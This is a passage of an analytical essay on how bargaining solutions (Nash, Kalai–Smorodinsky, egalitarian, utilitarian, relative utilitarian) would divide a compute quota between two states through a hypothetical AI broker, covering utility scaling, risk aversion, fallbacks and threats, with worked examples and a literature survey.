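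But willingness to pay depends partly on wealth. Suppose A would pay $100 billion for the whole quota and B $20 billion, and each would pay proportionately less for a part. The utilitarian solution gives A everything. The egalitarian solution gives A only one-sixth, because a sixth of $100 billion equals five-sixths of $20 billion. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each state half, whatever the two sums are. Rachmilevitch suggests reading this independence from the units used to measure each state's gains as a principle of justice, that nobody should get more because the other side would pay little. That is persuasive if B would pay little because it is poor, but if the reason is that B has few uses for compute, the principle gives compute to the state that would do less good with it.

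### How much the unit matters

If we write B's utility as k√(1 − x), changing k only rescales it. The next table shows A's share for three values of k.

| B's utility | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2√(1 − x) | 0.828 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| √(1 − x) | 0.618 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 0.5√(1 − x) | 0.390 | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.618 |

Halving B's scale from 2 to 1 reduces A's share by a fifth of the quota under the egalitarian solution and increases it by three-quarters of the quota under the utilitarian one. The smaller scale makes B seem to gain less from each unit of compute. The egalitarian rule makes up for this by giving B more compute, while the utilitarian rule moves compute to A, where it now seems to do more good. Depending on the scale, either rule can produce any division in which both states get something, so whoever sets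 the scale effectively chooses the division.

At k = 1.155, both rules give A 0.667, which is the Nash share. The Nash solution in effect derives an exchange rate between the two states' utilities from the problem itself, the rate at which a small transfer of compute turns one state's utility into the other's. *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* (Samet, 1985) contrasts the egalitarian solutions, whose weights someone must supply in advance, with a solution by the economist John Harsanyi, whose weights are derived anew from each problem. Samet suggests that deriving the comparison from the problem works only where the feasible set has a smooth edge. At a corner there is no single exchange rate, so the comparison has to come from outside the problem. Even on a smooth edge, the rate reflects the available outcomes and does not show which state benefits more.

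### Whose utility is a state's utility?

A state has no preferences apart from those of the people in it. The broker will mostly observe the choices of a leader or government, since they decide which risks the state takes. A leader who would lose office if the state received a humiliating share may refuse gambles that most citizens would accept.

Whether the broker uses a government's utility or its citizens' matters even for rules that don't depend on the units of utility. Suppose B's government values compute as √(1 − x), where x is A's share of the quota, while a fair summary of its citizens' interests would be linear. The Nash solution gives A 0.667 of the quota if the broker uses the government's utility and 0.5 if it uses the citizens'.

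Using the government's utility is practical because the government signs the agreement, so its utility determines whether the participation constraint holds. It is a much less attractive standard of fairness, because it counts a leader's political survival as a benefit to the country. The citizens' utility avoids this, but constructing it means combining the utilities of millions of people, which requires the same kind of comparison within B that the broker couldn't make between A and B. An election doesn't solve the problem, since a vote shows which option a citizen prefers but not how strongly.

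A designer could use the government's utility to work out which deals the state would sign, then use the citizens' interests to choose among them. The government might well object to a foreign-built system telling it what its own people want.

### Equal states or equal people

Suppose A has 300 million people and B has 6 million, both states value compute linearly, and neither gets anything without a deal. Sovereign equality is the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size. If the two states get equal weight on this principle, the Nash solution gives each half the quota, which is 50 times as much compute per person in B as in A. If the weights in the Nash product are proportional to population, A gets 98% and B gets 2%, which is the same amount per person. A utilitarian rule that multiplied each state's utility by its population would give A everything.

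A's share changes similarly in the original example, where B is risk-averse. The population-weighted Nash solution gives A 0.990 of the quota if A is the larger state and 0.038 if B is. With equal weights, A gets 0.667 whichever state is larger.

Population weighting passes the label test because swapping everything about the two states also swaps their populations. But it violates Nash's symmetry axiom, which applies regardless of how many people each utility represents.

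B could point out that the UN Charter rests on sovereign equality and gives every member one vote in the General Assembly. A could answer that a citizen of a large country shouldn't count for a fiftieth of a citizen of a small one. The stronger argument probably depends on what the compute is for. Population weights are reasonable for compute that runs hospitals, where the need grows with the number of patients. They are hard to defend for compute that a small state wants to protect itself from a large one, since the small state's need depends on the size of the threat as well as on its population.

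### A weighting that preserved the distribution of income

Economists who model climate policy have had to weigh regions of the world against each other for decades. They add up regional utilities and assume that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Without adjustment, maximizing this total means moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, which modellers who wanted advice about emissions regarded as a nuisance.

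*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) explains how climate modelers suppressed their models' tendency to equalize income across regions. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate how much utility an extra dollar yields in each region and period, and use the inverse as the region's weight. Finally, they run the model again with those weights. The method adapts economist Takashi Negishi's theorem about competitive markets.

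These models often use the logarithm of consumption as a person's utility, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption. An extra dollar then adds ten times as much utility for someone who consumes $4,000 a year as for someone who consumes $40,000. The Negishi weights are ten times larger for the richer person, so the two effects cancel and moving a dollar in either direction doesn't increase total weighted utility. In Stanton's words, the weights "freeze the current distribution of income". The modeller Alan Manne described them as each region's "dollar voting rights". Stanton also objects that the models treat extra income as less valuable when it goes to richer future generations, but not when it goes to richer regions.

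*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) quotes a defence from William Nordhaus, who developed the RICE climate model. He says that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative force. This fairly describes a model that simulates markets, but it is less help to a reader who takes the model's "optimal" carbon price as a recommendation.

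Lang reran RICE with every person's welfare weighted equally. Negishi weights were used partly to avoid large transfers between regions, which are politically unrealistic. Lang ruled out those transfers with an explicit constraint instead. With one carbon price for the whole world, the 2025 price was about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. With different prices in rich and poor regions, total emissions were 21% lower. The worldwide price is higher mainly because of Africa, which faces the greatest damage from additional warming and has the fastest-growing population. Africa's welfare counts for little under Negishi weights because the region is poor.

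A broker's developer could easily repeat the mistake by measuring gains in money or by adjusting the weights until the proposals looked realistic. Lang's method is better because limits on what states will accept belong in the feasible set and the participation constraint, where both states can see and dispute them.

### Scaling each state's utility from 0 to 1

The relative utilitarian solution rescales each party's utility so that disagreement is 0 and its best acceptable outcome is 1, then maximises the sum. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic basis for relative utilitarianism as a social choice rule. In the running example, the sum is x + √(1 − x), which is largest when A gets 0.75 of the quota. B gets the remaining quarter, which gives it half its maximum utility. The result is the same for every k.

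The rescaling still compares one state's gains with the other's. Pivato writes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) that the rule is "effectively legislating" that the parties' fallbacks are morally equivalent and that their best outcomes are too. The whole quota counts as 1 for each state, even if A needs the compute to keep its hospitals open and B wants it for entertainment.

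Pivato gives two arguments for relative utilitarianism. In the first, an arbitrator ranks bargaining solutions, and relative utilitarianism is the only one that is unbeaten in every ranking that satisfies certain axioms. One axiom requires the arbitrator to be indifferent between always giving A the entire surplus and always giving it to B. For states of 300 million and 6 million people, this amounts to assuming sovereign equality. In the second argument, someone expects to face a long random series of bargaining problems and to be equally likely to occupy each position in them. For a certain class of such problems, this person would prefer relative utilitarianism to every other rule that doesn't depend on the units in which utility is measured.

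In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) argues against the alternatives using the example of an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select a coin toss. But under the standard theory of rational choice, a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so a coin toss can't be better than both of them. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to either outcome is therefore not rational in this sense.

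Peitler turns the point into two axioms. The first requires that an outcome that is best without lotteries remain among the best once lotteries are allowed. The second requires that if two outcomes are both best, every lottery between them is too. Relative utilitarianism is the only solution that satisfies both axioms along with efficiency, scale invariance, and weak forms of symmetry and contraction independence.

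1. Start with a symmetric problem whose only efficient outcomes are (1, c) and (c, 1), with no lotteries. Efficiency and symmetry force the rule to select both.
2. Allow lotteries. By the two new axioms, both outcomes and all mixtures of them are now best. They form a straight line on which the utilities add up to 1 + c.
3. Take any other problem, rescaled so that each party's maximum is 1, and choose c so that this line just touches the feasible set. The points of contact have the largest total utility, and weak contraction independence makes them the solution.

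Peitler also imagines a randomising device that destroys the item with some probability and otherwise awards it by a fair coin toss. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would select the device even if it destroyed the item 99% of the time, because they rank any chance for both parties above certainty for one. Relative utilitarianism would always rule out such a loss.

Some philosophers and economists reply that an equal chance is a form of fairness, and that it must take priority over rationality. Peitler thinks coin tosses appeal for other reasons: people like being treated symmetrically in public, a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler sets these reasons aside by assuming an unbiased arbitrator and parties who care only about results. A broker between rival states can't make either assumption, and unlike an arbitrator,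 it can't impose an award on the loser.

The argument also has little force for a quota that the states can divide finely. Peitler acknowledges that the axiom about introducing lotteries rules out nothing when every feasible set is already convex, as in Nash's original theory. In the simplest version of the quota problem, with linear utilities, neither relative utilitarianism nor the ordinary utilitarian solution gives a definite answer.

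The rescaling also has the awkward effect that a state can gain by having fewer data centres. Suppose B in the running example has only enough data centres to use half the quota. Its best outcome is now worth less, so each unit of compute is a larger fraction of that outcome, and B's share under the rule rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The Nash solution doesn't change, because the division it selected is still available.

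### Using only rankings

A broker might try to avoid comparing the states' gains by asking each state only to rank the possible outcomes. As the previous section explained, Shapley showed that no acceptable rule for dividing something between two parties can rely on rankings alone. Kıbrıs describes a rule for three parties that uses only rankings and still benefits everyone, but it would be odd to add a third state to a bilateral negotiation just to use it.

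The more useful gap is that many ranking-based rules exist when the number of options is finite. For example, the broker could put forward five drafts that give A 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of the quota, have each state rank them, and choose the draft whose lower ranking is highest. This selects 0.5. If someone adds drafts at 0.55 and 0.65, the same rule selects 0.55, although neither state's preferences have changed. The outcome no longer depends on the choice of units, but whoever writes the list can influence it.

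*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) constructs a common scale by using the same probability measure to build both parties' utilities. A simple example of such a scale would set a state's utility for a division equal to the probability that a randomly drawn division would be worse for it. The two states' utilities are then equal at the median of the draws. If the draws are uniform, each state gets half, but if they cluster around a share of 0.7 for A, A gets about 0.7. Theorists have also tried weakening the requirement that a solution depend only on each party's ranking of the outcomes. According to Kıbrıs, this leads back to egalitarian-type rules, which need a comparison between the parties.

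### Asking only for directions

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag et al., 2025) proposes a mediator that asks each party only which direction it would like to move from the current proposal. If a party can't state a direction, the mediator can estimate it by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the party prefers one proposal to another.

A mediator that knows only which direction each party wants to move doesn't have enough information to find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. One party's cost is x² and the other's is (x − 1)², and each party's cost is 1 if they disagree. Both solutions are at 0.5. If the first party's cost becomes x⁴, it still wants to move towards 0 and the other party towards 1, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60.

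Their own method adds the parties' preferred directions at each step, weighting each by the distance between the current proposal and that party's favourite outcome. Without these weights, two opposite directions would cancel out and the talks would stay wherever they started. For the compute quota, A pulls towards x = 1 with strength 1 − x and B pulls towards x = 0 with strength x. The pulls balance at an equal split, however risk-averse either state is. In a simulation with ten agents, the researchers distorted five agents' cost functions without changing how those agents ranked outcomes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted in those agents' favour, but the new method's outcome stayed balanced.

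Measuring the distance between proposals, however, again requires a common unit. Suppose the negotiators describe each division by the performance of A's best model instead of by A's compute, and performance grows with the square root of compute. The midpoint on the new scale is a performance of 0.5, which corresponds to a quarter of the quota. A's share falls from half the quota to a quarter because the negotiators changed the variable, even though the states' preferences are the same. With two issues, such as compute and inspections, someone would also have to decide how many inspection days count as the same distance as 1% of the quota.

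The method's steps also don't account for what each state could get without a deal. If A could secure 0.6 of the quota alone, the process would still settle at 0.5, and A would refuse.

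## Risk aversion and the cost of being vulnerable

In the running example, the Nash solution gives B a third of the quota, although B differs from A only in being more cautious. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern is general. As Kıbrıs reports, a party gets more under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The theorem covers bargaining over riskless outcomes, such as fixed shares of a quota.

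A family of examples shows how large the effect can be. Suppose A gets a share x of the quota, A's utility is x and B's is (1 − x)^a, and both utilities are 0 if the talks fail. B's utility is linear when a is 1, and B becomes more risk-averse as a falls. The Nash product, x(1 − x)^a, is largest where 1 − x = ax, so A gets 1/(1 + a) of the quota. Each state's best outcome is worth 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is where x = (1 − x)^a. The last three columns of the table give A's share.

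| a | Chance of the whole quota that B values as much as a sure half | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | any division |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.8 | 0.724 | 0.843 |

The theorem doesn't cover the relative utilitarian solution, but in this example it is the harshest of the three on a cautious B.

### Why caution costs B compute

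*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) explains both halves of the theorem through the shape of the utility curve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky half is simpler. If we rescale B's utility to run from 0 to 1, making B more risk-averse raises the curve between its endpoints, because B now values any sure share more highly relative to a gamble on the whole. At the old division, B therefore seems to have a larger fraction of its maximum utility than A. The rule makes the fractions equal again by moving compute from B to A.

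The Nash solution compares percentage changes in utility instead. At an equal split, moving another 0.01 of the quota to A reduces B's utility by 2% if a is 1 but only 0.5% if a is 0.25, so a cautious B has to concede more. The same holds for any utility curve that starts at zero, because extra curvature always lowers the slope relative to the height.

These percentages also measure how much risk of failure each state would tolerate. At an equal split, A would accept about a 2% chance of losing everything for another 0.01 of the quota, while B would accept only about 1% if a is 0.5. The two tolerances are equal at the Nash solution.

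It is odd that attitudes to risk matter here, since the final division involves no gamble. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, discuss Roth's explanation that each side sees a "strategic risk" that the talks will collapse, because it doesn't know what the other will do. They object that Nash's model doesn't include this risk.

### Dislike of gambles, a bad fallback and urgent need

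A state might look vulnerable because it dislikes gambles, because it would suffer badly if the talks failed, or because it urgently needs some compute. The rules treat these conditions differently. Standard utility theory makes it hard to tell a dislike of gambles from an urgent need, because a single curve has to represent both B's attitude to risk and how quickly extra compute loses value for B.

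Volij and Winter separate risk aversion from the declining value of extra units by using economist Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which a cautious person discounts probabilities but values every unit of the good equally. Suppose B treats a chance p of getting some compute as worth p² times that amount. B then values a 71% chance of the whole quota as much as a sure half, as it does in the running example. But the efficient agreements now form a straight line, and the Nash solution gives each state half. Volij and Winter prove that when both parties are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, an increase in their risk aversion doesn't change the Nash division.

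The B in the running example and the B in Yaari's theory place the same value on any gamble between some share of the quota and nothing, so a broker that asked only about such gambles couldn't tell whether the Nash solution gives B a third of the quota or half. It would also have to ask about gambles with a guaranteed minimum, which the two value differently. An even chance of half the quota or all of it is worth a sure 0.73 of the quota to the first B and 0.625 to the second.

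A bad fallback reduces B's share even if B doesn't mind gambling between agreements. Suppose both states value compute linearly, but a collapse of the talks would harm B by the equivalent of half the quota's value, perhaps because war would hurt B more than A. B's gain from an agreement is then 1 − x + 0.5, and the Nash solution gives A 0.75 of the quota. B gets the remaining 0.25, which is less than the risk-averse B gets in the running example.

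Rausser and Simon prove a general version of this result. One bargainer can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher opponent under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In their illustration, the weaker bargainer desperately wants a deal but hardly cares which one, so it gets very little.

Now suppose B urgently needs the first 0.2 of the quota to keep its power grid running. Each unit of this compute is worth ten times as much to B as a unit is to A, and each further unit is worth half as much to B as to A. The next table compares B's share in all these cases, assuming the two states' utilities are in comparable units.

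| B's situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as A's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any share |
| Dislikes gambles, in Yaari's sense | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any share |
| Loses half the quota's value if talks fail | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | any share |
| Urgently needs the first 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.091 | 0.2 |

The Nash solution cuts B's share from 0.5 to 0.2 when B's need is urgent, but the grid needs only 0.2. The egalitarian solution leaves the grid with less than half of what it needs, because a small amount of compute already gives B as large a gain as A's.

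If every unit of compute were more valuable to B than to A by the same factor, only the utilitarian solution would give B more compute for that reason, and only if someone could establish that B's need was greater.

### Is it unfair to give a frightened state less?

The fairness objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions rests on three premises:

1. B fears catastrophe more than A does because of circumstances for which B is not responsible.
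2. A fair division doesn't give a party less because of a disadvantage for which it is not responsible.
3. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give B less because of its fear.

Whether B is responsible depends on where the fear comes from. A small state beside a strong rival didn't choose its position. The objection is strongest when A created the danger, for instance by massing troops on the border, because A then benefits from its own threat. But B's caution could also come from a leader who fears losing office, or from a decision to run the whole power grid from one data centre. A could reasonably object to making concessions for either.

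The principle that no one should get less because of an undeserved disadvantage is too broad. In the power-grid example, B gets a fifth because it has little use for more, and it isn't obviously unfair to give the rest to a state that can use it. The principle is more convincing when B concedes compute only to avoid a breakdown. B's share stays smaller even after both states sign and that danger has passed.

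Fear reduces B's share when B fears what will happen if the talks fail, but not when B merely dislikes gambles in Yaari's sense. The objection is therefore strongest against using B's bad fallback to extract concessions, particularly when the other side has made that fallback worse.

Mariotti's defence of the Nash solution as fair arbitration doesn't resolve this, because the Suppes–Sen test it uses depends only on the final utilities. The Nash division passes that test however badly B would have fared without a deal.

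One reply is that the Nash solution describes what the states would agree to by themselves, and a description can't be unfair. The description has some theoretical support. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, greater toughness makes breakdown more likely, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

Other models produce different results. Osborne studies a contest in which each side is unsure about the other and finds that a party's greater risk aversion can hurt its opponent. A party may want to seem more cautious than it is, whereas under the Nash solution it gains by seeming bolder. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that caution can also help a party when the two sides take turns making offers and have full information. So although the theorem holds for two formulas, it is an uncertain guide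 to negotiations.

B may have agreed to a broker because it hoped to do better than in direct talks, so even an accurate prediction of those talks wouldn't settle what the broker should recommend. A defender could argue that the formula only reflects an unfair situation, which is itself a reason to doubt that the formula alone can define an even-handed deal.

A better reply is that a cautious state values certainty, and the agreement provides it. In the first table, B's Nash share falls from 0.5 to 0.333 to 0.2 as a falls and B becomes more cautious. But B values these shares as much as a 50%, 58% and 67% chance of the whole quota, respectively, so the most cautious B comes closest to its best outcome by its own standard.

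This reply assumes that B's own standard is a good measure of how well off B is. Sen (1987) disputes a similar assumption in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a study of inequality within households. Sen argues that bargaining models leave out important information, and that measures of happiness or satisfied desire can hide deprivation because people with little hope learn to want less. Nash's utilities represent choices, not happiness, but the warning still applies. B's willingness to settle for a fifth of the quota may reflect the danger of its position rather than how much a fifth would benefit it.

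Bargaining weights could correct for B's caution. In the first table's examples, giving A the weight a/(1 + a) makes the weighted Nash solution an equal split. But a designer who wants an equal split could propose one directly. These weights would also let B gain by exaggerating its caution. Weights are easier to defend if they compensate for something both states can check, such as a threat A has made.

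Dividing the quota in stages is another way to help a cautious state. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* analyses talks in which each round applies the Nash solution to part of the total, with the previous rounds' results as the fallback. The more risk-averse party still gets at most half, but in the running example, splitting the quota equally between two rounds raises B's total share from 0.333 to 0.393. B bargains more firmly in the second round because it can no longer lose everything. This works only if A can't take back what it conceded in the first round.

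### When the agreement itself is dangerous

The theorem can fail when an agreement involves risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a party worse off than if the talks had failed. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such an agreement, so its risk aversion can increase its share.

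Suppose that under the quota agreement there is a 10% chance that A secretly exceeds its limit and gains a decisive military lead. B would then lose its share and suffer a harm of c, on a scale where the whole quota is worth 1. If A's share is x, A's utility is still x and B's expected utility is 0.9(1 − x) − 0.1c. Both states get 0 without a deal. If c is 1, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give A 0.444 of the quota. If B fears the betrayal more and c is 4, A gets only 0.278. If c is above 9, B refuses every division.

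The result changes if failing to agree is also dangerous. With c still at 4, suppose an unrestricted race would carry a 20% chance of the same harm to B. The agreement now halves that risk, and A receives 0.722 under the Nash solution and 0.591 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In this example, greater fear helps B when the agreement is more dangerous than no agreement and hurts B when it is safer.

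Li, Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of utility functions in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. When a party becomes more risk-averse, its bargaining position weakens, but the surplus to be divided also changes. The surplus tends to shrink if the agreement is risky and to grow if disagreement is risky. The opponent loses only if the surplus shrinks enough to outweigh the opponent's stronger bargaining position.

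Risk can help a cautious party even when it isn't catastrophic. In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White finds that a risk-averse party typically receives more when its own payoff from an agreement is uncertain, because the uncertainty makes it bargain more patiently. This gain can even exceed the harm from bearing the risk. The finding might apply to a state that doesn't know how useful its compute will be, though a small chance of national disaster differs from an uncertain return.

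Not all deals about dangerous technology therefore fall under Roth and Rothblum's exception. An agreement to share advanced models could, since B might be safer if neither state shared anything. A compute cap does only if B thinks the danger of being cheated outweighs the danger of an unrestricted race. The two governments may well disagree about that, and the broker would need to estimate both dangers to tell whether B's fear should raise or lower its share.

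Better verification would then change how the gains are divided as well as reduce the risk of betrayal. If B is safe without a deal, c is 4 and inspections cut the chance of betrayal from 10% to 5%, B's Nash share falls from 0.722 to 0.605. B's expected utility still rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and A benefits from a larger share.

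## What counts as no agreement

In Nash's model, a state's fallback sets the least it will accept (the participation constraint). It is also the baseline for measuring the state's gain in the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. The model uses the same pair of fallback values for both purposes, but a broker could use two different pairs.

The two brokers in the opening example both satisfied the participation constraint. One proposed 0.5 for A because it counted gains from zero, and the other proposed 0.6 because it counted them from the fallbacks of 0.4 and 0.2.

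The facts determine what each state could get by refusing, even if the answer is hard to find. But choosing the baseline is partly a question of fairness, so a broker can't settle it just by learning more about the two states.

### Alternatives that matter only as a floor

Under the outside-option principle, an alternative that a party would not use has no effect on the deal. Economists credit this principle to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986).

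Suppose A and B take turns making offers, are equally patient, and lose nothing but time while they talk. If the delay between offers is very short, they split the quota about equally. Now give A an alternative worth 0.4. A can threaten to leave unless it gets more than half, but B has no reason to believe the threat, because A expects 0.5 if it stays. If the alternative is worth 0.6, A would leave rather than accept half, so B offers 0.6, just enough to keep A from leaving. If we instead enter these alternatives in the Nash formula as A's disagreement utility, with B's at 0, A gets 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

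*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three ways talks can fail: a party walks out, an outside event ends them, or they drag on forever. The value of walking out only sets the minimum a party will accept. The baseline for the Nash formula depends on what pushes the parties to settle. If they mainly fear delay, the baseline is what each side receives during a deadlock, such as its income during a strike. If they mainly fear a sudden breakdown, it is what each side would have after one.

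When both the risk of breakdown and impatience matter and a deadlock is worth 0, each party's baseline is its breakdown value multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which outside events end talks and ρ is the party's discount rate. Suppose a crisis would start an unrestrained race worth 0.75 to A and 0.05 to B, and that λ and the two discount rates are equal. Their baselines are then 0.375 and 0.025, and the Nash solution gives A 0.675. But if A can also start the race by walking out, it won't accept less than 0.75, so it gets exactly 0.75.

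The principle depends on details of the procedure. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing the other side's offer. Binmore and colleagues report that when a party can also leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, a "final offer" is credible in some equilibria but not in others. They also find it worrying that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions from a similar model.

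*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle in the laboratory, where it performed well against the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The most common agreement gave both the same payoff. On average, the agreements were closest to the "deal-me-out" solution, the division nearest to equality that leaves neither party below its fallback. Some people accepted less than their fallback for the sake of equality, but they rarely did so when it meant giving up 62% or more of it.

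Fallbacks may still matter somewhat when they aren't binding. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants earned their fallbacks by doing a repetitive task. In free negotiation, they made roughly full use of their position when one fallback exceeded half the total. They made some use of smaller fallbacks, which is less than the standard formulas predict but more than a pure floor would imply.

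### How much the baseline changes A's share

Suppose A's current computing power is worth the same to it as 0.5 of the quota and B's is worth 0.3. An unrestrained race would favour A but waste resources, so its outcome would again be worth 0.75 to A and 0.05 to B. If both utilities are linear and the baseline is (d₁, d₂), the solution gives A a share of

½(1 + d₁ − d₂).

Anbarci and Feltovich note that every well-known bargaining solution gives this result when the parties are risk-neutral, though the utilitarian rule is an exception. The last column of the table assumes that refusing a deal really would start the race, and that the broker then moves its proposal just far enough to satisfy A.

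| Baseline | Value to A | Value to B | A's share | A's share if refusal means a race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal start | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Current holdings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Projected race | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same division in every row. Each state can gain at most 1 − d₁ − d₂, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the maximum, and equal gains have the largest product. Choosing among these three rules therefore makes no difference here, but the choice of baseline changes A's share by 0.35. The utilitarian rule needs no baseline but, as before, allows any division.

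The last column shows the limit of what a sympathetic broker can do for B. If A would do as well in a race as the projection suggests, no choice of baseline can get B more than 0.25. The choice then affects only how the two states divide the 0.2 of the quota that the race would waste. If A is exaggerating its prospects, the broker could propose 0.5 or 0.6 and expect A to sign. The expected result of a war is another possible baseline, though it is harder to estimate.

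Even a correct estimate of the fallbacks may be too simple, because the fallbacks can change as the parties settle part of the dispute. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, imagine two siblings who must divide an inheritance of 10 euros. A legal fight would waste 7 euros and leave the stronger sibling with 2 and the weaker with 1. The Nash solution adds half of the 7 euros to each fallback, so the stronger sibling gets 5.5 and the weaker gets 4.5.

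But the siblings could first agree to guarantee each other 2 and 1, then bargain over the remaining 7. If a fight over that remainder would also leave the stronger sibling with twice as much as the weaker, they can extend the guarantee in the same ratio. Repeating this step divides the whole inheritance into 6.67 and 3.33. By the same reasoning, if a race would always favour A over B by 15 to 1, however much of the quota was still in dispute, A would get 0.94 of the whole quota. Sharing the surplus equally is therefore more generous to B than it might seem, because B's weakness would otherwise count again at each stage.

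### Rewarding threats

In the linear formula, A gets another 0.05 of the quota if its own fallback rises by 0.1 or B's falls by 0.1.

Disagreement point monotonicity requires that a party's payoff rise when its own fallback improves. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) proves that, for two parties, only the egalitarian solution satisfies a strict version of this axiom together with contraction independence and other standard requirements. The Nash solution can fail the strict version when the feasible set has a corner. In the earlier problem with a corner at (0.75, 0.75), raising A's fallback from 0 to 0.1 leaves the Nash solution at the corner but increases A's utility under the egalitarian solution to 0.775.

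The axiom seems fair if A's fallback is a productive industry that A would give up. It is less attractive if A improved its fallback by stockpiling chips just before the talks, because a broker that follows the axiom gives both states a reason to stockpile.

Nash extended his theory in 1953 to let the parties choose the disagreement point. As Binmore and colleagues explain, each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the Nash solution then takes those threats as given. Suppose that without a deal A could go on training peacefully, which would leave A at 0.5 and B at 0.3. It could instead sabotage B's data centres, which would leave A at 0.45 and B at −0.05, worse for B than having no compute. If B can't retaliate, threatening sabotage raises A's share from 0.6 to 0.75. B gets 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would have had if nobody had negotiated and A had acted in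 its own interest.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how agents might compromise without actually bargaining, finds the same problem in general. When threats set the disagreement point, the Nash solution can produce outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own action.

Nash's theory requires threats to be binding. Sabotage would leave A 0.05 worse off, so without a commitment B could reasonably doubt that A would go through with it. A broker that used the sabotage outcome as its baseline would give A the benefit of the threat without A having to make it credible.

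### Whether any baseline is neutral

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a domestic quarrel in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke plays the piano and Matthew the jazz trumpet in neighbouring rooms, and both can play only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather both played than neither, while Luke would rather neither played. Braithwaite's calculation takes this difference into account and gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

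John Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Matthew gets more evenings because he can bear failed talks more easily, not because he has a better claim to them. Rawls adds that if Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's method would let him play as often as he liked. Rawls thinks the calculation lacks a morally acceptable starting point. He proposes instead that people choose principles without knowing their place in society, and he extends this to representatives of states who don't know how powerful their state is. Such representatives might well prefer an equal starting point over the projected race, although equal standing doesn't obviously entitle every state to the same amount of compute.

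The economist James Buchanan defended the opposite approach in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He starts from a "natural distribution", what people would hold under anarchy once each had put as much effort into seizing and defending goods as it was worth. An agreement lets them disarm and save that effort. The projected race gives a natural distribution in this sense, and by agreeing the states can save the 0.2 of the quota that it wastes. Buchanan accepts that a very unequal starting point could lead to something like a contract of slavery. But he argues that people can only begin from where they are, and that a party will not keep a kinder agreement if it could do better by fighting.

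David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) seeks a position between the two. His baseline lets parties keep what they could get alone but removes anything they gained by making others worse off. The test for this proviso is how B would have fared if A had not been there. The baseline therefore excludes any advantage A would gain in a race by sabotaging B's data centres. If the states would be at 0.5 and 0.3 without the sabotage, A's share falls from 0.85 to 0.6. The proviso would probably allow A to refuse to sell its own chips to B, because B wouldn't have had them without A, but probably not to pressure a third country into refusing.

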